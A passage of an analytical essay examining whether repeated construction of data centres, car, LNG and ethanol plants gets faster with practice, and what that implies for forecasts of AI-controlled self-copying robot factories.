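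Owners have a stronger reason to save time than money. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that chips lose about $500,000 in value per megawatt each month, whether or not anyone can use them. Saving $1.1 million per megawatt by using modules is therefore worth about as much as opening two months sooner. This helps explain why companies pay for larger crews and temporary equipment even when repeating a design would otherwise have made the next building cheaper.

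### When electricity became the slowest item

A data centre can open only when its building, power supply and chips are all ready. At Abilene, the building was initially the last of these to be ready. The site already had a substation in 2022, and after its owner expanded it in 2024, it could supply the first two buildings. The first shell was complete by December 2024, according to Cleanview, and fitting it out took another nine months.

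By September 2025, power was the only part of Colossus 2 left to finish. The site had enough chillers for about 200 megawatts, but workers were still connecting the gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi. They finished within about six weeks.

The wait was longer at New Albany in 2026. Meta had ordered two gas power plants of 200 megawatts each because the local grid could not supply enough. Drone video from 31 August showed turbines running at about 69% of the first plant's capacity. In infrared, the roof vents were warm on four of the six tents next to that plant and cold on the other two. Twelve more tents to the north looked complete but had no power. Epoch expects six of them to open by the end of November 2026. The other six, which took less than a year to build, need a third power plant and may stand empty for almost two years, since Epoch does not expect them to open until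 mid-2028.

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana has a similar gap between construction and opening. Crews finished the first three buildings by September 2026, 21 months after they began clearing land, but Epoch AI expects the opening to wait for gas turbines due at the end of 2028, according to *Meta Hyperion*. Epoch may be too cautious, since Meta could find temporary power for some buildings sooner.

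Construction is still the slowest part of the project at some sites. At Abilene in July 2026, the large new substation looked complete while crews were still fitting out the last four buildings. Bontigui and colleagues expect a national shortage of electricians from 2027, which could make construction the slowest part again in states such as Texas and Ohio.

Phillips-Robins estimates in *The Compute Coalition* that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. To avoid waiting for power, companies have started to treat the power plant as another repeated product. For Abilene, Crusoe ordered 10 turbine units from GE Vernova in December 2024 and 19 more six months later. It had 360 megawatts of generating capacity on site by January 2026, about 13 months after crews began clearing land for the turbines.

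## Car, battery and process plants built in series

Car makers also build one plant after another, and Tesla's Shanghai factory is probably the most quoted example of a plant built quickly. Tesla broke ground in January 2019 and delivered the first cars at the end of that December. Its next two car factories, in Texas and near Berlin, took much longer. The dates below come from Tesla's announcements. The last column gives the number of months from first deliveries until the plant could make about 5,000 cars a week.

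| Plant | Site work began | First deliveries | Months | Months to 5,000 a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | January 2019 | December 2019 | 12 | about 10 |
| Berlin | February 2020 | March 2022 | 25 | 12 |
| Texas | July 2020 | April 2022 | 21 | about 13 |

The later plants were no faster to build or ramp up, but Tesla had not copied Shanghai. In October 2020 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that Berlin would use a new battery pack, large single-piece body castings and a new paint system, and that this brought significant production risk. The older factories were to switch about two years later, once the technology was proven. Intel, by contrast, kept new methods out of its new factories until the development line had adopted them.

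Permits also delayed Tesla's Berlin plant. It was making test cars months before the state of Brandenburg granted the final environmental permit in March 2022, and deliveries began within three weeks of that. The fairest comparison, though an imperfect one, is between Tesla's two production halls in Shanghai, which are on the same site but were built for different models. Each took about a year from the start of work to first deliveries.

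The Chinese car maker BYD took about 16 months from the start of construction to the first car at its plants in Thailand and Brazil. But the Brazilian plant began by assembling kits shipped from China, so it had less to install before opening. Labour inspectors stopped part of the work there in December 2024 after finding labourers in conditions they likened to slavery. The battery maker CATL needed just over three years to produce its first cells in Germany. Its next European plant, in Hungary, has about seven times the planned capacity of the German one, so comparing their build times would mostly show the effect of size.

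Car and battery makers change too much between sites for their plants to show the effect of reusing a design. Process plants, which turn a raw material into fuel or chemicals in a continuous flow, are closer to true repeats.

### Gas plants made of identical units

Liquefied natural gas (LNG) is natural gas chilled to about −162°C so that it becomes liquid and fits in a ship. Engineers call the unit that chills it a train. Most exporters build a few very large trains, but the American company Venture Global buys many small factory-made ones and installs them in pairs, called blocks. Its first plant, Calcasieu Pass in Louisiana, has nine blocks, and its second, Plaquemines, has 18.

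Regulatory filings give the date each Calcasieu Pass block first produced LNG. LNG Prime's *Venture Global says two more Calcasieu Pass liquefaction blocks ready for service* covers the first six blocks, and its *Venture Global LNG says Calcasieu Pass liquefaction blocks 7-9 ready for service* (2023) covers the rest. The gaps between successive blocks were 21, 9, 16, 39, 4, 44, 12 and 47 days. The first four gaps average 21 days and the last four 27, so the blocks did not come faster with practice. For the last three blocks, only three to eight days passed between the regulator's permission to let gas in and the first LNG, so the spacing must have come from earlier work.

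The blocks at Plaquemines started closer together on average, but the pace slowed. By early June 2025, about six months after the first LNG, 13 blocks had permission to take gas, or roughly one every two weeks. The other five took until 21 October, or about four weeks each. The slowdown may be partly due to a late power supply, which can hold up a plant even when its trains are factory-made. According to Argus Media's *US clears Plaquemines LNG to bring block 12 on line* (2025), Venture Global was running the first phase on temporary generators, and could move them to the second phase only when a contractor had finished a 710-megawatt power plant.

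The plants as a whole can be compared from the final investment decision, when the owner commits the money:

| Plant | Investment decision | Months to first LNG | Months to commercial service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calcasieu Pass | August 2019 | 29 | 68 |
| Plaquemines, first phase | May 2022 | 30 | 53 |
| CP2, first phase | July 2025 | 24 (planned) | |

Plaquemines took a month longer than the first plant to go from investment decision to first LNG, even though the first plant had to cope with a pandemic, two hurricanes and a faulty power plant. The first phase of Plaquemines is a third larger, which accounts for some of the difference. Counting from the investment decision also understates the construction time. Venture Global's *Semi-annual Status Report* (2026) on Plaquemines puts the start of construction in August 2021, nine months before the decision, so the plant took about 40 months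 to produce its first LNG. Enerdata's *Venture Global starts commercial operations at 20 Mt/year Plaquemines LNG (US)* (2026) reports that the company called the 53 months to commercial service among the fastest ever for an LNG plant on a new site, but the company was counting from the investment decision.

Commercial service, which begins when a plant starts delivering to its long-term customers, came 15 months sooner at the second plant. Venture Global had a reason not to hurry, because until then it could sell cargoes on the open market, often for much higher fees than those customers would pay, according to Argus Media's *Plaquemines LNG approved to start final block* (2025). Venture Global says Calcasieu Pass needed the extra time for repairs to its power plant. Several customers took the company to arbitration over the delay, and the Portuguese firm Galp won its case. The 15-month difference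 may therefore reflect better equipment or pressure from customers.

There is no sign that Venture Global's Plaquemines plant was cheaper to build than Calcasieu Pass, the plant it copied. The company borrowed $5.8 billion to build 10 million tonnes of yearly capacity at Calcasieu Pass, or $580 per tonne, and $21 billion to build 20 million at Plaquemines, or $1,050 per tonne. Loans are a poor measure of cost, since the share that owners pay themselves can vary and prices rose sharply between 2019 and 2022. Even so, a large saving from repetition would be hard to reconcile with these figures.

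The third plant, CP2, stands next to the first. Blum (2026), in *Venture Global plans to become the world's largest gas exporter*, reports that the company expects to begin start-up in July 2027. That would be five or six months faster than its predecessors, and the first real gain in speed in the series.

### One contractor, seven trains

The rival exporter Cheniere gives a clearer view of what happens from one unit to the next, because a single contractor, Bechtel, built seven mid-sized trains in a row at Corpus Christi in Texas. Cheniere announced when it took over each train, and for most of them it or the trade press reported the first LNG as well:

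| Train | First LNG | Handover | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 2024 | March 2025 | about 11 weeks |
| 2 | June 2025 | August 2025 | just over a month |
| 3 | September 2025 | October 2025 | 38 days |
| 4 | November 2025 | December 2025 | 3 to 7 weeks |
| 5 | late February 2026 | March 2026 | about a month |
| 6 | | June 2026 | |
| 7 | August 2026 | August 2026 | about 3 weeks at most |

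Final testing took 11 weeks for the first train and half as long for the second. It had hardly changed further by the fifth, though the seventh may have been quicker again. Cheniere credits lessons from the first train for the improvement. This is believable, but some of the 11 weeks went to work that did not need repeating, because Bechtel handed over the first train together with systems that the later ones share.

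Cheniere gave Bechtel the order to proceed in June 2022 and received the last train 50 months later. A cut of about seven weeks in the testing of one train is roughly 3% of that time. Nearly five months separated the handovers of the first two trains, and after that a new one arrived every two to three months, with no further trend.

Bechtel could not have applied many lessons from one train to the next, because it was building them at the same time. The monthly reports in Cheniere's *DOE Semi-Annual Report* (2026) show crews pouring concrete on trains 4, 5, 6 and 7 in September 2025, while train 3 was still being tested. Finding a fault during testing could help crews test the next train, but by then that train's foundations and most of its steel were in place.

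The project is ahead of schedule, as Cheniere says, but the contractor's guaranteed date for train 7 was in 2027, and a contractor can beat a late date without learning from earlier builds.

Cheniere's next project will test how well a design can be reused years later by a team with many new people. On a call with investors, Cheniere (2026) described the train it plans to add at its Sabine Pass plant in Louisiana as a replica of the six already there, the first of which began production in 2016. Construction should start in early 2027.

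### Ten units that rarely ran together

Plants made of small identical units can also be slow to build. At Elba Island in Georgia, the pipeline company Kinder Morgan installed ten tiny trains of a movable design by Shell. Construction began in November 2016 and the first unit entered service in October 2019, nearly three years later, according to NS Energy's *Elba LNG export project*. Venture Global took less time to produce LNG from a plant four times the size, though the two intervals start and end at slightly different points.

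The other nine units followed within 11 months, or about one every five weeks. Kinder Morgan started them out of order, with the tenth entering service before the seventh. A fire shut down the second unit before the last one entered service in August 2020, and the second was still out of action that November. The ten had therefore never all run at the same time, and the plant had loaded six cargoes in 11 months, as S&P Global (2020) reported. A list of start dates would show a completed series even though the plant was not working as planned.

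### The ethanol boom

American fuel-ethanol plants of the 2000s came closest in this group to a long production run. These dry mills grind whole maize kernels, ferment the starch and distil the alcohol. The US Department of Agriculture described the plants as "cookie-cutter" and the business as a franchise, in which two design-and-build groups, Broin and the partnership of Fagen and ICM, supplied most of the buyers. The groups standardized the process, the equipment and the control system. Fagen had a *Form of Lump-Sum Design-Build Agreement* (2006) for a plant making 100 million gallons a year, with blanks for the owner's name and the location.

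The table shows four plants that Fagen built, with the schedules and costs that their owners announced when work began:

| Plant | Start | Million gallons a year | Planned months | Cost per gallon of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson, Illinois | early 2003 | 40 | 15 | $1.34 |
| Central City, Nebraska | July 2003 | | 11 | |
| Fairmont, Nebraska | December 2005 | 100 | 14 | |
| Hartley, Iowa | 2007 | 110 | 15–16 | $1.55 |

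Fagen's planned construction time did not shrink. The 11-month plant was an exception because its owner had to produce ethanol by the end of June 2004 to qualify for state tax credits. It would be the first plant Fagen had built so quickly, according to Biodiesel Magazine's *Construction begins on Nebraska ethanol plant*. But the later plants were more than twice as large. Fagen planned to add about 2.7 million gallons of capacity per month of construction in Robinson and about 7 million in Hartley. Practice may have allowed it to build larger plants in the same time rather than plants of the same size in less time.

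The cost figures show no large saving from repeat building. According to *Plant size*, a study of dry-mill costs, the cost of a plant rises with its capacity raised to the power 0.836. A plant 2.75 times as large as Robinson's should cost 2.33 times as much, or about $125 million. The owner of the Hartley plant expected to pay about $170 million, 36% more. Higher prices for steel, equipment and labour explain most of the difference. The Chemical Engineering Plant Cost Index, which tracks these prices, rose by about 30% between 2003 and 2007. Adjusted for size and prices, Hartley's expected cost was slightly higher than Robinson's, even though the industry had built dozens of plants in between.

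The builders may have learned to build for less and kept the savings, as Chinese boiler makers could when their order books were full. Demand was strong enough for that. Biodiesel Magazine's *Speeding Right Past 100* reports that builders had become faster and could put up several plants at once, but that new customers waited as long as 18 months for the best builders to start, which would have been longer than construction itself. Some customers went to less experienced newcomers instead.

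Dave Vander Griend of ICM said that plants from the experienced builders consistently exceeded their rated output and reliability. He was selling such plants, but if he was right, later copies improved mainly in how they ran.

These plants were not all alike. One of the Hartley plant's sister plants had a difficult water supply, so its owner, VeraSun, decided to recycle all the plant's water. A VeraSun executive told Construction Equipment Guide that this made the design unique.

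### Records that fall without learning

Companies tend to publicize their fastest build times. Tesla's 12-month build in Shanghai is much better known than its 25-month build in Berlin. This selective publicity can make chance variation in build times look like a learning curve.

Suppose a firm builds 20 plants and never improves. Each takes 24 months on average, with a standard deviation of 4 months from bad weather, late parts and luck. If the firm announces only its records, the public should expect to hear roughly the following:

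| Plants built | Expected record (months) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24 |
| 2 | 21.7 |
| 5 | 19.4 |
| 20 | 16.5 |

Fitting Wright's formula to the first and last rows gives a learning rate of about 8% per doubling, close to what studies of reactor fleets report as real. A wider spread of build times would give a higher rate.

The ethanol schedules have a different weakness. They are plans made at groundbreaking, so they don't show which plants finished late. The LNG filings, where the gains from repetition look smallest, are the most trustworthy of these records because the regulator had to approve every unit, including the slow ones.

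A firm whose first plant goes badly may never build a fifth, so long series come disproportionately from firms that were good at building from the start. Because of this selection, their fifth plants will look better than other firms' first plants even if no firm learned anything.

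## Projections for copying automated factories

The longest series of ethanol and gas plants had only dozens of similar units. Several recent forecasts describe much longer series, in which AI controls robots that build factories, and the factories make more robots. A single design could then have thousands or even millions of copies. How quickly the number grows depends partly on whether later copies are built faster, and the forecasters use very different evidence about that.

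### Where the forecasts get their learning rates

Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) relies the most on experience curves. They first estimate how fast robots could multiply with today's technology if AI could control them as well as people control their own bodies. American manufacturers add value each year equal to about half the value of their buildings and machines. At that rate, capital could reproduce itself in about two years, and Davidson and Hadshar expect better management by AI to shorten this to a year or less.

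They check the estimate with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots in five months would require building new factories within weeks, so they allow one to two years. They then shorten this to about a year because AI would replace paid planners and engineers.

After that, growth speeds up. If robots become half as expensive to make, the existing robots can make twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. To estimate how soon this might happen, Davidson and Hadshar collected experience curves from other parts of the economy. The last column of the table gives their figures as learning rates.

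| Source of the estimate | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Equivalent learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law (computer chips) | 0.2 | 97% |
| Robots, according to ARK Invest | 1 | 50% |
| Hardware industries | 1 to 2.5 | 24% to 50% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Energy industries | 2 to 10 | 7% to 29% |
| Chemical industries | 1 to 10 | 7% to 50% |

One projection is that the number of robots will double one to five times before the growth rate doubles, which corresponds to a learning rate of 13% to 50%. Reactor fleets have shown a learning rate of about 8%, which means that the number built must double about eight times to halve the cost.

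None of these figures measures construction time. The industry rows come from the product prices and costs that Nagy and colleagues collected. According to a footnote in *The Industrial Explosion*, the figure for the whole economy counts spending on research, not units made. It therefore applies only if research on robots doubles whenever the number of robots does. The investment firm ARK Invest does not publish the data behind its estimate. The argument also assumes that a robot or factory that costs half as much takes half as long to make, but at Barakah costs fell and construction times did not.

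Davidson and Hadshar extend the curves over about 30 doublings, from fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots ever made to 100 trillion, which is about as many as 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power. Even the slowest curve in their range would cut the doubling time from a year to a few days. They warn that the calculation covers only robots, and that factories, machines or infrastructure could improve more slowly and hold back the rest. The record of plant building suggests that this would happen.

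The one-year estimate also assumes that owners reinvest everything the robots produce. In the discussion under *The Industrial Explosion*, one of its authors says that if owners reinvested only 20%, as the economy does today, each doubling would take five times as long. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives an example in which factories can copy themselves in two years but owners use only 75% of them for that, so the number of factories doubles about every two and a half years.

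Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, uses a 20% learning rate taken from solar power. At that rate, ten doublings would cut the cost of a humanoid robot from $100,000 to about $10,000. He uses the learning curve only for cost and estimates speed from car production. The world's car factories make 135 billion kilograms of cars a year, which he calculates is enough for about a billion 80-kilogram robots if half the capacity could be converted. He thinks this might take under five years. Once that capacity was used up, each new large plant would take about two years to build. Todd guesses that very capable AI could make the expansion two to ten times faster than past ones, but he has no data for the multiplier.

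Denain and Rivière's study for Epoch AI, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), examines how fast output has grown in past emergencies, how long factories take to build and which parts would run out, instead of using an experience curve. Their estimates of floor space suggest that a factory can make about as many humanoid robots as cars. If so, converting every car factory would yield some 80 million robots a year, less than a tenth of Todd's figure.

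Parts are the tighter limit in Denain and Rivière's study. A humanoid robot needs several precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. The world makes enough of them for only about 500,000 robots a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think producers could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Their forecast leaves out robots that help build robots, so it covers the period before self-copying begins.

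Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, uses US government tables of what each industry buys from the others to calculate how fast the economy could reproduce itself if robots and AI did all the work and nothing else changed. The result, in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), is about one doubling a year. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* starts from today's economy, which has too few machinery and metal plants to grow that fast, and limits each industry's output to what its installed capital allows. In this model, energy is the slowest essential industry to expand, and its output takes about four years to double the first time and about half as long the second.

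Binder deliberately keeps technology fixed in these two parts, so growth never speeds up through practice. His construction times are assumptions. He puts the best current practice for a large plant at about six months, notes that most factories take one to two years, and suggests that robot crews working day and night could finish in three to six months.

Binder, like Denain and Rivière, uses Tesla's Shanghai factory as a benchmark. He counts 168 days for its construction, and they count eight months to the first trial cars. Tesla's next two car plants took about twice as long as Shanghai to deliver their first cars. A forecast that assumes every automated factory will match Shanghai treats one of the best results people have achieved as the average.

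### A first factory that takes 24 months

A simple example shows how much a long forecast depends on the incompressible share. Suppose the first automated factory takes 24 months to build, the learning rate is 15%, and practice cannot shorten 40% of the time. DeJong's formula then gives the time for the xth factory in months:

24 · [0.4 + 0.6·x^(−0.234)]

| Factory | 40% of the time is fixed | None of the time is fixed |
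|---|---|---|
| 1st | 24 months | 24 months |
| 8th | 18.4 | 14.7 |
| 64th | 15.0 | 9.1 |
| 1,024th | 12.4 | 4.7 |
| about the millionth | 10.2 | 0.9 |

With the fixed share, every factory takes at least 9.6 months to build, no matter how many its builders have completed. Without it, the formula gives a build time of less than a month for the millionth factory.

The 40% is illustrative, since nobody has measured the share for an automated factory. If the share were 20%, the 1,024th factory would take 8.6 months, and if it were 60%, about 16 months.

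### Copies begun together

A self-copying programme would build many factories at once, so builders could not apply lessons from one copy to another begun on the same day. Suppose each finished factory builds one copy of itself, and then all of them start another round. Starting from one factory, the number doubles each round. Builders start all 512 factories in the tenth round with the lessons of the first 512, so each takes as long to build as the 513th would in a series built one at a time. Each round adds only one doubling of experience, however many factories it contains.

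Going from one factory to 1,024 takes ten rounds. If parts, power and sites are always available, and each factory starts copying itself as soon as it is finished, the ten rounds take the following time:

| Assumption | Years from 1 factory to 1,024 |
|---|---|
| No learning | 20 |
| 15% learning rate, 40% of the time fixed | 14 |
| 15% learning rate, none of the time fixed | 10 |

Learning saves six years in the middle case. But most of the growth would happen without it, because every round of copying doubles the number of factories.

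The fixed share matters even more in later rounds. With it, the rounds shrink towards 9.6 months, and the number of factories settles into ordinary exponential growth, doubling at that pace. Without it, the rounds shrink so quickly that all future rounds together take only about 13 years, at which point the formula gives an infinite number of factories.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord analyses the same effect for AI systems that design better AI systems. He shows that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time each cycle takes shrinks towards zero. He thinks it more likely that cycles have a minimum duration. If each cycle also improves the system by the same proportion, growth speeds up for a while and then becomes exponential again, at a faster rate than before. The case for a minimum seems stronger for factories than for software,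 because each cycle includes digging foundations and installing machinery.

Starting many copies at once gives up some learning, but the loss is often worth accepting. If the owner of the first factory in the example built nine more one after another, the last would take 18 months instead of about 22, but the whole series would take more than 14 years. Nine copies started together would all be ready in about 22 months. Finishing one copy before starting the other eight would shorten each of those eight builds by only about a month and delay their completion by nearly two years. The main reason to wait is the risk of repeating a serious fault in all nine copies.

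The loss is greater when separate organizations do the building. If one organization builds 1,000 factories, the last takes about 12.5 months. If ten organizations build 100 each and share nothing, their last ones take 14.5 months, and with a hundred organizations the last ones take 18. Jessica Lovering, who led the 2016 study of reactor costs, makes a similar complaint about past nuclear programmes in Axios' *Factory-built nuclear reactors can cut costs, think tank says*. In the United States and even Japan, she says, different utilities and builders had about 20 different reactors under way at the same time. She recommends making reactors in factories, which would also concentrate the experience in fewer places.

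### Why shorter construction speeds growth less than expected

Halving the construction time does not halve the time in which the stock of capital doubles, because a factory still has to produce enough to pay for its copy. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* sets this out with a simple equation. Let r be the growth rate if new capital were ready at once, and τ the average wait before it starts working. The actual growth rate g satisfies

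g = r·e^(−g·τ)

When the wait is short, g is close to r. When the wait is at least as long as the doubling time, the economy's growth rate depends mostly on the wait, and more productive machines raise it only a little.

Builders buy materials gradually over a project, so Binder reckons that the average wait is about half the construction time. Take an economy that would double every 12 months if construction were instant:

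| Construction time | Average wait | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 12 months | 19 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 16 months |
| 6 months | 3 months | 14 months |

Cutting construction time from 24 months to 12, which takes more than a thousand copies in the earlier example, shortens the economy's doubling time by about 16%. Halving the cost of all capital while construction still takes 24 months would shorten the doubling time from 19 months to 12. By Davidson and Hadshar's reasoning, the same saving would halve the doubling time, because they do not include a separate construction delay.

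### How automated builders might learn

Robots and AI could avoid several of the losses that human builders suffer. If one AI system ran every site, a lesson from one could reach all the others the same day, so building at many sites would no longer divide the experience. Human firms have trouble sharing lessons even between their own plants. Robot crews would not disperse between projects, and a complete record of each job would prevent most forgetting. The robots could also work 168 hours a week.

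Simulation might help even more, because an automated builder could test the whole sequence of work, find pipes that clash or cranes that block each other, and finish every drawing before anyone pours concrete. In Bolisetti and colleagues' forecast, the largest single saving came from avoiding rework.

Most of these advantages would show up in the first factory, which leaves less to learn afterwards. If automated builders avoid the usual beginner's mistakes and finish the first plant in 14 months instead of 24, and the shortest possible build time is still 9.6 months, later practice can save at most 4.4 months per plant. A forecast should therefore not combine a very fast first factory with the steep learning curve of people who made those mistakes.

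Binder roughly estimates what instant sharing might add in existing factories. Within a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Studies suggest that differences in management, research, computing and education explain about a third of the spread in productivity. Binder assumes that AI could bring every plant up to the better standard in these four areas, and finds that this would speed up growth only modestly.

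Some steps would take time no matter who did the work. Binder assumes that automation removes all regulatory delay and that robot crews match the fastest builds on record, but he keeps minimum times for concrete to harden, furnace linings to cure, catalysts to settle and chip yields to rise. A chip now takes about 90 days to pass through an advanced factory, and he assumes AI could cut this to about 30. With these limits and several other changes, such as cheaper machines that wear out sooner, he estimates the economy could double every four to eight months. Removing all regulatory delay is a strong assumption, given that licensing one Korean reactor took 64 months.

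Simulations have limits too, since they include only known problems. Intel's engineers would hardly have thought to model the length of a cooling hose before it ruined a process. Each new site also has different soil, water and grid connections, and builders are likely to use the best sites first.

Raw materials can become harder to obtain as output grows, which works against the experience curve. Binder estimates that after several doublings of the economy, mining copper, nickel, lead or zinc could need two to three times as much equipment per tonne. The effect on total growth is small in his model, at about 0.02 a year out of 0.79. Readers of the forecasts have raised other shortages:

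- **Suppliers.** A reader of Todd's essay argues that car factories depend on whole regions of parts makers, and that precision robots could take 20 years to go from the laboratory to mass production.
- **Mines.** A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* puts the time to find and assess a deposit at over a decade, followed by more than four years for permits and construction. The commenter was answering one of the authors, who had argued that producers would find new sources or substitutes as prices rose, as they have in the past.
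- **Energy.** Another commenter notes that a solar panel takes one to four years to generate the energy needed to make another, so a factory that ran only on solar power could not copy itself faster than that. Others answer that future panels or fusion could shorten the time, and that some plants already double within days.
- **Chips.** Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* doubt that producers could double the output of advanced chips every year. Binder replies that chip plants are a small share of the capital required, so investors could make up for the slow construction by starting more of them.

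These limits all allow rapid growth, but they rule out a forecast in which the doubling time keeps falling because one product, such as a robot arm, keeps getting cheaper.

### Would more capable designers reach the same plateau?

In the discussion under *The Industrial Explosion*, a reader asked whether experience curves should be steeper for AI that is much more capable than people, arguing that such an AI would learn more from each unit and so need fewer doublings to halve a cost. One author replied that learning ten times as much per unit would be like having built ten times as many units. That would bring one large gain, after which costs would fall along the same slope as before.

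The reader then asked whether ten-year-olds, paid by their rich parents to build robots, would match Tesla once they had built ten times as many. The author thought they would probably stop improving much earlier and might never produce a working robot. Both came to agree that experience curves flatten. The author suggested that a curve levels off near the limit of the current technology or of its designers' ability to invent, and that AI might keep improving after people had stopped.

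The reader gave examples of large differences in ability. Firewood probably cost about the same for hundreds of thousands of years, despite people's vast experience of gathering it, until they began felling trees with machines. Ancient builders might have needed a thousand failures to make a rope bridge that modern engineers get right on the first try. The author agreed that the advantage could be very large but was unsure whether it would come as a series of one-off gains or as a permanently steeper learning curve.

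For factories, the difference between the slope (how fast practice shortens the work) and the floor (the part practice can't shorten) matters more than either of them said. In the 24-month example, learning ten times as much from each factory cuts the build time of the 1,024th from 12.4 months to 11.3, because practice can shorten only part of the work. A better design could reduce the fixed part, for instance by replacing poured concrete with bolted steel. If that lowered the fixed share from 40% to 20%, the 1,024th factory would take 8.6 months. Meta's tents are a small example of this kind of design change. But a new design also brings back some of the first-of-a-kind problems, so the builders have to make enough copies afterwards to recover the lost time.

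No one has data from which to estimate how automated builders' output changes with experience. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, show how much depends on it. Their starting scenario has a billion humanoid robots in 2050. If people continue to organize production as before, there are about 4 billion by 2100, well below the human population. They then add robots that help build more robots from 2050, at a net rate of 4% a year:

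| Change in this rate for each further billion robots | Robots equal people in number |
|---|---|
| Rises by about 5% | about 2083 |
| Stays the same | about 2090 |
| Falls by about 5% | about 2100 |

Shared lessons would raise the rate, while poorer sites and scarce parts would lower it. Zaccone and colleagues assume a value for the rate because robots don't yet build robots on a large enough scale to measure it.
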